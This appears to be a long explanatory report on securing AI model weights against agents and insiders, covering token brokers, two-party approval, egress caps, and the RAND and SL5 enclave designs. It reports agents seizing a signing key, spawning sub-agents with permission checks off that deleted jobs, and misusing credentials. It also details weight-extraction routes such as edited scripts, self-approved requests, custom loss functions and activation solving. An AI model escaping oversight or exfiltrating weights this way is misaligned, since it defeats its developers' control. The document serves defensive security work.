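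The answer is to limit renewal as well. Aembit's *Refresh token support for MCP authorization flows* (2026), from a company that sells access control for software, describes single-use refresh tokens that all stop working after a set total lifetime. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes a similar rule for delegated work, in which no permission may outlast the one it came from. If Ruth approves a two-hour task, her agent can receive eight 15-minute tokens in a row but not a ninth. If it starts a second agent ten minutes before the end, that agent gets ten minutes of access.

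Even a firm deadline may not stop work already under way. A job that the agent submits a minute before the deadline can run all night under the job's own account. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that when someone withdraws a permission partway through a task, the system must interrupt the agents, because a check at the start is not enough. It also describes "orphaned instances", agents that keep running after their supervising agent is shut down. To end Ruth's task, the company has to cancel the task's jobs and helper agents as well as its token.

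An agent can also do damage before its token expires. A one-terabyte checkpoint takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, so a single 15-minute token would last long enough. Reading a password takes far less time. Shortening token lifetimes further would soon interfere with ordinary work without preventing this kind of damage.

A fast agent may be able to steal checkpoints before even a short-lived token expires, so the protection has to come from the token's scope. A token that cannot read checkpoints cannot be used to steal them, however long it lasts. If a task needs large files, the company can also cap how much data leaves. Short lifetimes are most useful against leftover credentials, such as the key Ruth saved months ago or the year-long tokens that OpenAI's rebuilt package service issued.

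### The confused deputy

The token from the table stops Ruth's agent from reading a checkpoint itself, but the agent could still edit the evaluation script so that the nightly job copies the weights for it.

Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, after an old case that *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells. A compiler, the program that turns source code into runnable code, had permission to write to a system folder because it kept statistics there. A user without that permission asked it to save debugging output and gave the name of the billing file in the same folder. The compiler used its own permission to carry out the request and overwrote the billing file.

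The paper defines the problem with four conditions. Let (o, r) be the right to perform operation r on object o, U the requester, and D the deputy.

1. U lacks the right: (o, r) ∉ Priv(U).
2. D has the right: (o, r) ∈ Priv(D).
3. U sends D a request.
4. D performs r on o because of that request.

In Ruth's case, o is a checkpoint and r is reading it. U is her agent with its narrow token, D is the nightly job's account, and the request is the edited script.

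Papers on AI agents usually treat the agent as the deputy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who isn't allowed to open the personnel database and asks an agent with access to look up everyone's salary. The intersection rule blocks this request because the employee's rights don't include salaries. Applying the rule to Ruth's agent doesn't help in the same way, because the agent's token is already narrow and the excess rights belong to the job.

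According to NVIDIA's *Workload Overview*, all workloads in a workspace on its DGX Cloud Lepton computing platform run as the same default service account. Every user with access to the workspace therefore has the same access to whatever an administrator has opened to that account. If that included a checkpoint store, an agent able to start any job in the workspace could read the store, even if its user's own permissions were narrow.

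One proposed defense is to check combinations of actions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes how the design in *Bounded Agents* keeps a history of each session and rejects forbidden combinations, even when each action is allowed on its own. This could stop an agent that edits a script and then submits it to a privileged queue. It would be less effective for Ruth's nightly job, which starts on its own schedule, because the agent's only action is the edit Ruth asked for.

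The company could instead apply the intersection rule to the job, so that it runs with only the rights that both its account and the code's author have. When the nightly job runs code that the agent wrote, the store would deny it access to checkpoints. This is secure, but it breaks the evaluation, which has to load a checkpoint. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists a requirement related to the intersection rule, that every step in a chain of delegation be traceable to a human's grant.

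If a human reviewed every change before a privileged job ran it, the evaluation would still work. But the reviewer would have to notice a harmful line in a large and growing amount of agent-written code, and code that copies weights can look much like ordinary checkpoint handling.

The most convincing reply is to split the job in two. A small, fixed program that agents cannot edit loads the weights and answers test questions. Ruth's script runs under a different account and can only send questions and receive answers. The agent can then rewrite the script freely, because the script never has permission to read the weights. The fixed program is still a deputy, so it has to refuse requests for raw weights or for files at a path the script chooses. Securing one short program that rarely changes is easier than checking every research script. However, this arrangement doesn't help with research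 that needs direct access to the weights.

### The broker as a target

A broker gathers valuable credentials in one place. OpenShell's gateway can store refresh tokens, cloud keys and a user's login token, and it issues the tokens that identify sandboxes. An attacker who controlled the gateway could use every credential it holds and perhaps pose as any sandbox. OpenAI's agents gained a similar ability when they took the package service's signing key, which let them create their own credentials.

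Credentials have to be stored somewhere, and a company can watch and patch one broker gateway more easily than hundreds of laptops with keys in their configuration files. That advantage disappears if the old copies stay where they were. OpenShell can import a key from a user's command-line session, but the import doesn't remove the original. For NemoClaw's identity feature, NVIDIA tells operators to clear the refresh token and client secret from the host's session after setup, because they otherwise remain available until the process ends. An agent running outside the sandbox could still find them.

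Workload identity reduces what the gateway has to store. On Amazon's cloud, the gateway can prove its identity through the machine it runs on and request temporary keys, so it needs no permanent Amazon key. An attacker on that machine could make the same requests while the intrusion lasted, but couldn't steal a permanent key.

An attacker who controls the gateway can reach whatever is open to the roles Amazon lets it assume. If one of those roles can read checkpoints, so can the attacker, even if no agent's policy ever allowed it. The company can avoid this by giving the research gateway no such role and running a separate broker for the weight environment, with its own administrators and signing keys. The weight store would have to reject anything the research gateway issues. An agent that took over the research gateway would still gain a great deal, including source code and experiment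 results, but it would need a second break-in to reach the weights.

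## Anthropic's two-party authorization and limits on outgoing data

A separate broker can keep research credentials out of the weight environment, but some engineers still need access to convert checkpoints to new formats, move them between clusters and find out why one won't load. At Anthropic, an employee who needs the weights for such work must first get a second person's approval. The company also limits outgoing data to slow down anyone who gets in without approval.

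### What Anthropic introduced in May 2025

Anthropic announced both measures with Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its Responsible Scaling Policy defines these levels and calls for stronger protections as models gain dangerous capabilities. The ASL-3 Security Standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". "Most attackers" covers criminal groups, hacktivists, terrorists, corporate spies and some insiders, but not governments that target the company specifically.

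Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) mentions more than 100 new controls and describes four at some length. Two-party control governs access to the weights. Egress limits restrict how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights. Allowlisting lets staff devices run only approved software. Stricter change management adds reviewers, signed changes and named owners for sensitive code. Anthropic regarded most of these controls as established good practice and called only the egress limits experimental.

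Allowlisting is probably the least effective control against a staff agent. It blocks unknown programs, which is useful against malware, but the agent is an approved program. The command shell and Python interpreter it uses are also approved, because engineers can't work without them. Any code the agent writes will run inside software the company has already allowed.

In the plans it published in October 2024, Anthropic (2026) paired multi-party authorization with mandatory review of production code to remove persistent, high-privilege access to weights. Multi-party authorization stops one person from opening the checkpoint store alone, but that person could still edit a program that opens it for them. Code review is supposed to catch such edits.

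### What changed in 2026

Anthropic listed ten notable controls on weight security in its February 2026 Risk Report, including several that its 2025 descriptions did not mention. Only approved company devices can log in to systems that contain weights. Privileged cloud identities must reauthenticate every hour. Sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations, even when the credential is valid. Cloud policies stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter.

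Most of these controls work against a thief who takes a credential and uses it elsewhere. Ruth's agent uses her credential on her approved laptop, inside the approved network and in a session she has just authenticated, so it passes all of those checks until the hour is up. The storage restriction still helps because it limits where the weights can go, whoever makes the request.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February and dropped the lists of required controls, which it had found "overly rigid". The ten controls therefore describe current practice. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says its protections will stay at least as rigorous as today, though the specific methods may change.

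According to the security blog ai.rud.is (2026), in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic's August report listed the same ten controls but redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Anthropic had already redacted a footnote to the two-party control in February. Withholding weaknesses from attackers is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't tell how many exceptions the approval rule has. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi (2026) considered the August disclosures moderately good news, assuming the company isn't silently leaving out the worst.

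The closest thing to a public statement about agents and weights is Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026. It explains that by April the company's use of autonomous agents had outgrown its traditional access controls and monitoring, so Anthropic reduced the number of "human and automated accounts with standing access" to systems that hold weights or customer data. Anthropic gives no figures, but "reducing" implies that some automated accounts kept their access.

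Anthropic's descriptions of two-party control refer to employees. They don't specify whether an agent may file a request or can use a permission its user has obtained. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar listed which internal systems a compromised model could reach among the questions Anthropic had not fully answered.

### One request, step by step

Suppose Ruth has to copy a checkpoint to a test cluster inside the weight environment, and Tomas, a fictional colleague, is the second party. Under multi-party authorization, her request goes through five steps.

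1. **Request.** Ruth names the checkpoint, the operation, the destination and how long she needs. She touches a physical security key to prove that she is there.
2. **Stated purpose.** She explains why the task needs the weights themselves and not just the model's answers.
3. **Independent approval.** Tomas, using his own account and device, compares the purpose with the request and approves or refuses it.
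4. **Time-limited grant.** The system gives Ruth permission for that operation on that checkpoint and withdraws it after, say, an hour.
5. **Log.** The system records the request, the purpose, both identities and every read that follows, in a place neither of them can edit.

Anthropic describes the first four steps in much the same way but does not specify how narrow a grant is. For the fifth step, it describes central logging and monitoring of access to critical assets, including weights.

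The security of the scheme comes from needing two failures at once. As an illustration, suppose an attacker has a 1% chance per year of taking over any particular employee's account. The chance of getting both Ruth's and Tomas's is

P(both) = P(Ruth) × P(Tomas, given Ruth)

If the two events are independent and each has a 1% chance, the chance of both is one in 10,000. But if any of 50 colleagues can approve, the attacker needs only one of them. The chance of getting at least one is about 39%, which raises the combined risk to roughly one in 250. A company can avoid this by having the system choose the approver from a small group.

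When agents are involved, the two approvals may not be independent. If Ruth's and Tomas's agents read the same code library, a single injected comment could hijack both. The second probability then approaches 1, and Tomas's approval adds almost no protection.

### Where approval fails against agents

Tomas has an agent too, and if approving a request means clicking a button on an internal page or running a command, an agent in his session can do it. Tomas might have told it to clear his routine notifications, so it could approve the request without being hijacked. One agent with access to both sessions could also make the request and approve it. The log would then show two people agreeing when neither knew about the request.

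The remedy is to put approval on separate hardware where no agent runs, such as a phone or a small dedicated device. An ordinary security key provides part of this protection, since software can't press it. But most keys have no screen, so a touch proves that somebody was present without showing what they thought they were approving. An agent could send its request just as Ruth reached for the key to log in to something else. The device therefore needs to display the request. Anthropic requires the employee asking for access to use a physical key, but its description doesn't specify how the second party confirms.

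A separate device doesn't help if Tomas relies on an agent to tell him what he is approving. Ruth's agent may draft the request, and his may shorten it to "routine copy for a failed evaluation", leaving out an unusual destination. No person would have read the original. The system that enforces the grant should generate what Tomas sees: the checkpoint, its size, the operation, the destination and the expiry time. It should show Ruth's purpose separately, as her claim. If the request involves running code, his approval should apply to a cryptographic fingerprint of that exact code, so that any later edit cancels the approval.

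Anthropic has used Claude in code review since at least 2025, when it helped with routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. According to Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6, by February 2026 people reviewed code before it entered shared codebases, and a Claude model also looked for mismatches between a change's stated purpose and its actual effects. This check is a useful addition to human review, but there is a gap because research code enters the main codebase less consistently. Ruth's evaluation script is research code, and it runs in a job that can load every checkpoint.

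The habit of approving requests is harder to fix. Users of Anthropic's coding agent accept the great majority of its permission prompts, and the Sabotage Risk Report describes similar habits among the company's own staff. Anthropic found that human review of agents' commands was weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because almost none of the reviews turn up anything malicious. A majority of users also let code changes and simple commands through automatically. People may take more care over a request for weights, since these prompts are low-stakes. Still, if Tomas handled 200 requests a week and one in 10,000 was harmful, he would see a harmful one only about once a year.

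The company can add harmless test requests to Tomas's queue that he should refuse, and measure how many he catches. If they made up 2% of the queue, he would see about four a week. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way.

A better remedy is to send the approver far fewer requests by giving researchers ways to use the models without exposing the weights. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) includes a candidate project from February to route all interaction with its models, even in research and training, through programming interfaces rather than raw weights. The company began two other projects instead.

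An incident in April shows the advantage of such interfaces. Contractors at data-labeling companies obtained a key that let them use several Anthropic models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had kept from general release. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the contractors could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks, but that nobody took any weights. Anthropic could therefore end the misuse by cutting off their access.

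The last weakness is that a grant can last longer than the task that required it. Anthropic's grants expire automatically, but Anthropic does not say after how long. The hourly login for privileged cloud accounts confirms only that Ruth is still there, not that she still needs the checkpoint. If a grant lasted as long as her session, she could keep it for a week by touching her key every hour. As with a broker's tokens, the grant and any jobs started under it should end with the task, and Tomas should have to approve any renewal.

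Even a short grant of access can extend to an agent it wasn't meant for. If Tomas approves an hour of access for Ruth and her agent runs in the same session, the agent gets that hour of access too. The system should attach the grant to a separate session or a single named program that her agent cannot control.

According to ai.rud.is's account of the August Risk Report, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this because it wasn't monitoring that employee's agents. The company has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the bypass. Nothing in the account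 suggests that the agents touched model weights, but the episode is another reason for the storage service to keep its own log.

### How long a copy would take

Egress limits work on a different principle. They exploit the size of the weights, which are far larger than most things that have a legitimate reason to leave a secure environment. The following figures are an illustration and don't describe any company's actual model or limit. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The time needed to send it out is

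time = (parameters × bits per parameter) ÷ (rate per channel × number of channels)

| Rate per channel | 8 bits, one channel | 4 bits, one channel | 4 bits, ten channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 7 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days | 11 hours |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 1.3 years | 46 days |

Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte", so copying them would take several times as long as the 8-bit column suggests.

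The 4-bit columns show the effect of compression. Rounding each parameter from 8 bits to 4 halves the file size, often with only a modest loss of quality. A thief can compress further than a developer would, because a damaged copy of a leading model is still valuable and more training may repair some of the damage. A cap on outgoing data that looks safe for the full file should therefore be several times stricter.

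Parallel channels make a bigger difference, but only if the company limits each connection or machine instead of the total data leaving the environment. With a limit on each machine, ten machines can send ten times as much as one, and an agent that can submit jobs can easily use ten. With a limit on the total, the machines have to share it, so using more of them gives the agent no advantage.

The total can't always be low, however, because machines that serve the public have to send out answers. If they produce a million tokens a second at about four bytes each, the answers alone take up 32 megabits per second, enough to carry the illustrative model out in under three days. A thief who hid data in 1% of that traffic would need about 289 days. An environment that only stores checkpoints or trains on them sends much less and can have a much stricter limit, which is a good reason to keep it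 separate from the machines that serve the public.

A cap only slows a theft, which gives staff time to notice and respond, so the right cap depends on how long they take. On July 19, OpenAI's responders began stopping the agents' runs five and a half hours after the first alert. In that time, an unobstructed transfer at 1 gigabit per second would have copied the whole model twice. At 10 megabits per second, about 25 gigabytes would have left, or 2.5% of the model, which is too little to run it.

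An agent could stay below any rate that triggers an alarm by sending a little data every day for months. The company therefore needs to track the total sent to each destination as well as limit the rate, so that someone has to review the transfers before any one destination has received, say, 50 gigabytes.

These measures do not protect small secrets, because a password or the source code for a training method can be sent in an instant at 100 kilobits per second. The cap also does not protect a checkpoint that someone has already copied to a research cluster with looser limits. OpenAI belatedly discovered one more checkpoint during its July lockdown, which suggests how easily a company can overlook such a copy.

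In its May 2025 announcement, Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data "preliminary" and expected that rates would eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to remove weights before detection. In February 2026 it said only that the limits make a large theft slower and easier to detect. It gave no rate on either occasion and did not say whether the limit applies to each machine or to the total, so the company cannot be placed in the table. Setting limits had a useful side effect, Anthropic reported, because it forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

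Blocking outbound traffic may matter as much as capping its speed. In the security effort it began in April 2026, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so an agent there should need an approved destination to send any data out. The SL5 Standard also has a bandwidth rule for its weight enclaves.

### The dispute over insiders

Two-party approval is mainly a defense against people inside the company, and the ASL-3 standard covers only some of them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on May 14, 2025, the same month Anthropic activated ASL-3. It lists internal employees among the attackers the standard covers, but a footnote limits this to "basic" insiders, who have neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process weights. The standard excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have persistent access or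 can request time-limited access. Previously, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

The term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because it is defined by access rather than skill, and it includes anyone who can file a two-party request. Anthropic built the approval system for these employees. The system may well stop a dishonest one, but Anthropic does not claim to be highly protected against this group.

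A critic outside Anthropic challenged the company over this in 2025, mainly because of its cloud providers. Anthropic runs its models on machines belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it promises in its policy to protect against corporate espionage teams. The critic argued that such a team at one of these providers, with an executive's backing, could get physical access to the machines and extract the weights, and that Anthropic was breaking its own commitment unless it could stop them. The critic thought an attempt was unlikely, with about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider it worth the risk within a year.

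Anthropic staff replied that ASL-3 protections extend to cloud environments without exception, and that the May 14 footnote put this threat out of scope because people with access at a partner company count as insiders. A staff member pointed out that US government guidance on insider threats also uses "insider" broadly, and doubted that executives would approve such a theft. At current capability levels, the staff member worried mainly about individuals and small groups of terrorists, not rival technology companies.

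The critic answered that nobody they had asked read "insider" that way. Most had taken the excluded group to be perhaps 50 to 100 Anthropic employees, while the broad reading might cover 2,000 to 3,000 people. The staff member then said they had understood sophisticated insiders to be people with *authorized* access to weights, and did not know why the policy referred to access to *systems* that process them. The critic thought this made matters worse, because data center staff who could reach the machines but had no authorization would now be back in scope, and Anthropic would have to be highly protected against them. The staff member's impression was that Anthropic did have that protection. Another participant cited Amazon's Nitro servers, whose design gives operators no way to read customers' data. The critic replied that attackers with physical access to hardware have often defeated such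 designs.

The critic and the staff member did not settle their dispute. The critic seems right about the wording, since readers could not have worked out which people the policy excluded, and even the staff member defending it understood it differently from its actual wording. Neither side had public evidence to show whether a cloud provider could actually take the weights. The staff member promised to push for clearer language, but in February 2026 Anthropic repeated the same definition, still based on access to systems.

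### Is an agent an insider?

The two readings can give opposite answers about whether the standard covers Ruth's agent. Ruth can request access to the weights, and the agent works in her session. If the definition depends on access to systems, the agent is a sophisticated insider and the standard excludes it. If it depends on authorization and only Ruth has been authorized, the agent is at most a basic insider, and Anthropic must have robust controls against it. Anthropic wrote the definition for people, and it isn't obvious how to apply it to a program that uses a person's access rights.

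Whether the standard covers an agent's actions also depends on who is behind them. If a criminal group hijacks the agent with injected text, the standard applies, because it covers criminal groups. Anthropic already treats the compromise of employees' devices as one of six main lines of attack, and a hijacked agent on Ruth's laptop closely resembles malware. If the agent overreaches without any outsider's help, no attacker on the standard's list is involved.

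Anthropic addresses that last case in its reports on misaligned models, where the dangers it assesses include a model copying its own weights out of the company. The argument there relies partly on weight security. In the Sabotage Risk Report, Anthropic assumes that its ordinary security measures make it difficult to remove weights, and says it would revisit the argument if a model of similar ability proved able to remove them. But it also says that its security monitoring is designed for outside attackers and malicious human insiders and "may" limit misaligned models too. The weight protections it relies on do not cover any insider who can request access. The assumption therefore has least support when an agent is working in such an employee's session.

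The assumption may still be true. Copying several terabytes past a limit on outgoing data is hard for anyone. Anthropic also reported in February that it had seen no incident suggesting that a model was seriously pursuing a goal of its own. In the same report, it said that Opus 4.6 very occasionally used credentials in ways its user had not intended, slightly more often than the previous model did.

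By October 2026, Anthropic had begun calling its models "insiders". One goal in the roadmap, due by January 1, 2027, is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for concerning behavior by insiders, "both human and AI". The equivalent step for access, as opposed to monitoring, would be a rule that an approval given to an employee does not extend to agents running in that employee's session. To enforce it, the weight store would have to distinguish the agent from the employee, which it can't do while the agent uses the employee's login.

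## Weight enclaves: from RAND's recommendations to the SL5 Standard

A company doesn't need to distinguish Ruth's requests from her agent's if the weight store rejects both. It can keep the weights on separate systems that accept no logins from the research environment, and offer researchers a limited set of operations instead of the files. RAND recommended much of this in 2024. Two years later, the SL5 Standard turned the strictest version into a design for a whole network.

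### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies, and grouped protective measures into five security levels. Each level describes what a company would need to stop a certain kind of attacker and includes everything from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions for access to weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access control and a log of who opened the weights |
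| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, hardware security keys, a watch on copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few central copies, fewer people with access, hardened interfaces |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state-backed groups | Physically separate storage, output limits enforced in hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or hardware that cannot release the weights |

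RAND first recommends centralizing weights at SL2, calling it critical to move all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems. But its detailed list for that level still lets researchers copy weights to another server, as long as the company prevents or tracks down copies that break the rules. At SL3, staff can no longer make their own copies, and any new full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

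The limits on people also start at SL3. For example, RAND would let 100 people run their own code on the weights with restricted output, 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Some of the experts thought weights could not be secure unless access was cut to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND argued that better interfaces would ease this conflict.

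At SL3, nobody should be able to read a copy of the weights directly unless they are on an isolated network. RAND offers three arrangements for researchers. They can use operations that the security team has checked, such as sending text and receiving an answer. They can run any code they like in an environment that limits total output, for example to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. They can also work freely in a room with no network connections, where guards make sure no storage device enters or leaves.

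RAND's sample limits on output conflict with its own advice about how much data a thief needs. It suggests giving each approved researcher a gigabyte a month and allowing perhaps 50 accounts, which together could take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of a one-terabyte model. But RAND also advises companies to assume that a thief needs only a tenth of the full file size or less, and the 50 accounts could remove a tenth in two months. Fifty dishonest researchers are unlikely to conspire, but one poisoned code library could cause 50 agents that read it to steal the weights without coordinating.

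RAND's benchmarks do not address AI agents as credential holders, and the limits above are on the number of people. From SL2 upward, a company must also track which services and processes have access. That would cover an agent with its own account, but not one working in Ruth's session. A hardened interface helps in both cases because it offers the same few operations to whoever is using the login.

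### The enclave

Thiergart and colleagues start from RAND's top security level. Their SL5 Standard is a preliminary draft, dated March 2026 and posted in May, from a nonprofit task force that worked with security engineers from AI companies. They thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, but note that this doesn't imply endorsement. They assume an attacker comparable to a thousand experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

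Staff write code and run experiments on the SL5 Network, which serves as the research environment and has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It contains the weight enclaves, which serve as the weight environment. These are isolated networks that hold the protected models and every system that needs direct access to them. The public can't reach anything in either environment, because the standard is for companies that use their best models mainly for their own research.

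Each enclave must fit in a single facility. A company can have several enclaves, but it may not link them directly by network. Only authorized software that has been tested and cryptographically signed may run inside, and nobody may open an interactive coding session there. New code and queries to the model may enter the enclave, and results may leave at a limited rate. Transfers too large for that rate must use encrypted physical media.

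Thiergart and colleagues require hardware to enforce the rate limit but give no figure for it, leaving companies to set it according to the size of the model and the attackers they expect. If the weights are not much larger than the results that need to leave the enclave, the company must find other controls. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by removing the model's reasoning from its answers or by combining results inside the enclave before sending them.

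The standard's numerical requirements mostly concern buildings and staff. Links between sites need two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers. Racks that process protected models need shielding that reduces electromagnetic emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. At least two authorized people must always be present in the secure area, and someone from the most thoroughly vetted group must help authorize any operation on weights.

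### What the standard provides for AI agents

The SL5 Standard is mainly meant for a company whose AI research is nearly fully automated, so its design includes agents. When an agent uses a protected model, the model runs in the enclave and sends out its next command as text. A program in the research environment carries out the command and returns the result. Experiments that models write also run in the research environment, on confined machines with limited privileges. Running in the enclave does not let a model open its own weights as a file, so Ruth's agent has no more access to them than Ruth has through the query interface.

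Thiergart and colleagues also suggest saving bandwidth by having a protected model send out only a high-level plan, which a less capable model outside would carry out. Another advantage is that the agent with access to the company's research systems would be the weaker of the two.

Another provision is relevant to prompt injection. A company must hold all outside data, including prompts, code, configuration files and training data, in a separate staging area until it passes screening for adversarial content. People review what the screening flags. This requirement would have applied to the code library that Ruth's script imports, but the authors concede that the best available detection is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

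The standard classifies misaligned models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out as a distinct kind of insider threat, but it has no measures specific to them yet. Thiergart and colleagues argue that defenses against states overlap substantially with those a company would need against such models, and they expect later versions to cover this threat in more detail. They mention that an advanced model might send hidden messages by varying the electromagnetic emissions of its hardware, which is one reason for the shielded racks.

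The draft is much vaguer about ordinary logins. It doesn't specify which credentials an agent may hold, whether an agent may request an operation on weights, or how to stop an agent from approving a request in an employee's session. Its vetting rules apply to people, and its dual authorization rule requires two authorized individuals. A company could follow the draft closely and still have the problem of Tomas's agent clearing his notifications. For agents that staff use, this gap probably matters more than radio shielding.

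### Where research tasks run

Under the SL5 Standard, a system goes inside the enclave if it needs direct access to protected weights and stays outside if it doesn't. Applied to common research tasks, the rule gives this result:

| Task | Where it runs | What crosses the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Editing code | Research environment | Nothing |
| Testing a script on a small dummy model | Research environment | Nothing |
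| Reading evaluation scores | Research environment | Scores come out |
| Querying a protected model | Enclave | Text goes in, answers come out |
| Fine-tuning a protected model | Enclave | Data and settings go in, progress figures come out |
| Interpretability research on a protected model | Enclave | A requested measurement goes in, a summary comes out |
| Converting a checkpoint to another format | Enclave | Approved code goes in, a success or error report comes out |
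| Moving a checkpoint to another site | From one enclave to another | The weights, on encrypted physical media |

Ruth does most of her work outside the enclave, including repairs to the evaluation script. Finding out why a checkpoint won't load is harder, because she can't open a session in the enclave. She would have to reproduce the fault with a dummy checkpoint or submit a diagnostic program for approval. That program could report the names and sizes of the stored arrays, but its error messages would need checking too, since they can include the data that caused the error.

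Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a narrower task, is difficult to move behind an interface. So is interpretability research, which studies how a model arrives at its answers by examining the numbers it computes. In both, researchers usually write their own code and run it with the weights in memory. RAND observed that popular debugging and interpretability tools give full access to the weights and so fail to meet its requirements for interfaces.

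### Returning results without the weights

In a simple fine-tuning service, Ruth could name a model, upload training examples and choose settings from a list. The enclave would train the model and send back progress figures. The new checkpoint would stay inside the enclave, under a name she could use in later queries.

The list of settings has to be short. Suppose Ruth could supply her own loss function, the formula that measures how badly the model is doing during training. Such formulas often include the weights themselves, for instance to keep them from growing too large. Her agent could submit

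loss = w₁

where w₁ is the first weight in the model. The service would then report that weight as the loss, and a loop over the others would copy the whole model. RAND warns that an engineer could easily extract weights through a service that accepts arbitrary loss functions, or through one that reads a single weight at a time.

For trusted researchers who need more freedom, RAND describes an interface with two operations. One takes input vectors and returns the output of the model's final layer. The other takes gradients for that output, which describe how the researcher wants it to change, and returns gradients for the inputs. Ruth could calculate any loss outside the enclave, so her formula would never run next to the weights.

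Even this interface leaks something. In its last step, a language model typically multiplies a list of d internal numbers, h, by a matrix of weights, W, to get a score for every possible next token:

z = W h

The matrix W turns the model's d internal numbers into a score for each possible token. If the service returns all the scores, someone who collects them for d suitably varied inputs can work out W up to an unknown mixing of its columns. With 10,000 internal numbers and 200,000 possible tokens, W contains 2 billion weights, which is only 0.2% of a trillion-weight model, so losing it is minor. Returning only the chosen token, or a few rounded scores, makes W much harder to recover.

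Interpretability can leak far more. Suppose a tool returns the numbers entering one of the model's internal matrices, x, and the numbers leaving it, y. They satisfy y = W x. With d independent examples placed side by side as the columns of X and Y, anyone can solve for the matrix exactly:

W = Y X⁻¹

For d = 10,000, that reveals 100 million weights, and the same method works on the next matrix. A rate limit is poorly suited to this case because legitimate research also produces enormous files. Recording 10,000 two-byte numbers in each of 100 layers takes 2 megabytes per token, so a study of a million tokens would produce 2 terabytes, twice the size of the illustrative one-terabyte model.

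The enclave should therefore do the analysis and return only the findings. Ruth might ask which of 10,000 texts most strongly activate one part of the network, and receive 20 titles with a score for each. Or she might ask whether a simple classifier can tell true statements from false ones using layer 40's activations. The enclave would train the classifier and return its accuracy.

Malicious code could still hide data in such summaries. A score with six decimal places can carry about 20 bits, so a report with 1,000 scores could hide 2.5 kilobytes. Sending a terabyte that way would take 400 million reports, but a single report could easily hold a password. Rounding the scores to two decimals cuts the capacity by two-thirds and usually makes little difference to the researcher.

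No interface can stop people from learning from the model's answers. A thief who collects enough answers can train another model to imitate the original, which is called distillation. Thiergart and colleagues therefore list a model's outputs among the assets to protect. At SL3, RAND recommends limiting how many queries each credential can make.

### How agent-written code gets in

Suppose Ruth's agent invents an interpretability measurement that the existing interface doesn't offer. It writes the code and tries it on a small model in the research environment. The company then tests and reviews the code, and an authorized signer signs the approved version with a cryptographic key. After the code crosses the boundary, the enclave's accelerators (the chips that run the model) check the signature and reject any code that has changed since the review.

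This crossing is the weak point because the company deliberately brings an agent's code into the enclave that holds the weights. A signature proves that somebody approved this version of the code, but not that the code is harmless. Once inside, the code can read what the agent could not, which makes the signed program another confused deputy.

The signing key also becomes a target. In July, OpenAI's test agents took the package service's signing key and reached tokens for the platform that builds and deploys code. If a similar platform could get code signed automatically, an agent that controlled it wouldn't need to fool a reviewer. The SL5 Standard calls for hardware-protected storage for the accelerators' own keys, but it doesn't specify who may request a signature or whether an agent may. The safest arrangement is a signing system that accepts no credentials from the research environment.

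Volume is not the only difficulty in reviewing agent-written code. The standard mentions that the code may contain text intended to mislead another model the company uses to help with the review. Even a short script may depend on large libraries. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass a strict review at SL4, because they depend on so much other software.

Operations that each pass every check may still be unsafe in combination. One might copy some weights into working memory, another might compress them, and a third might write the result to a log. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack. They suggest having the chip's built-in software check that operations run in an approved order, or merging small operations into larger ones that the company has verified as a whole. They don't yet know whether either method will work for training, fine-tuning and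 interpretability.

From SL3, RAND recommends that at least two people approve any change to the interface's code. From SL4, at least 24 hours must pass between the proposal and the change taking effect, so that an attacker who controls several employees' devices can't propose and approve something overnight. The delay is also useful against AI agents, which can do a lot in one night.

A company can also reduce the number of crossings. If the interface offers a good set of measurements, Ruth's agent can usually choose settings instead of sending code, and settings are easier to check. But the company may be tempted to keep adding options until the settings amount to a programming language. When harmful code does get through, the outbound limit still restricts how much it can send, but doesn't stop it from damaging a checkpoint.

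### Training at several sites, and the time to build

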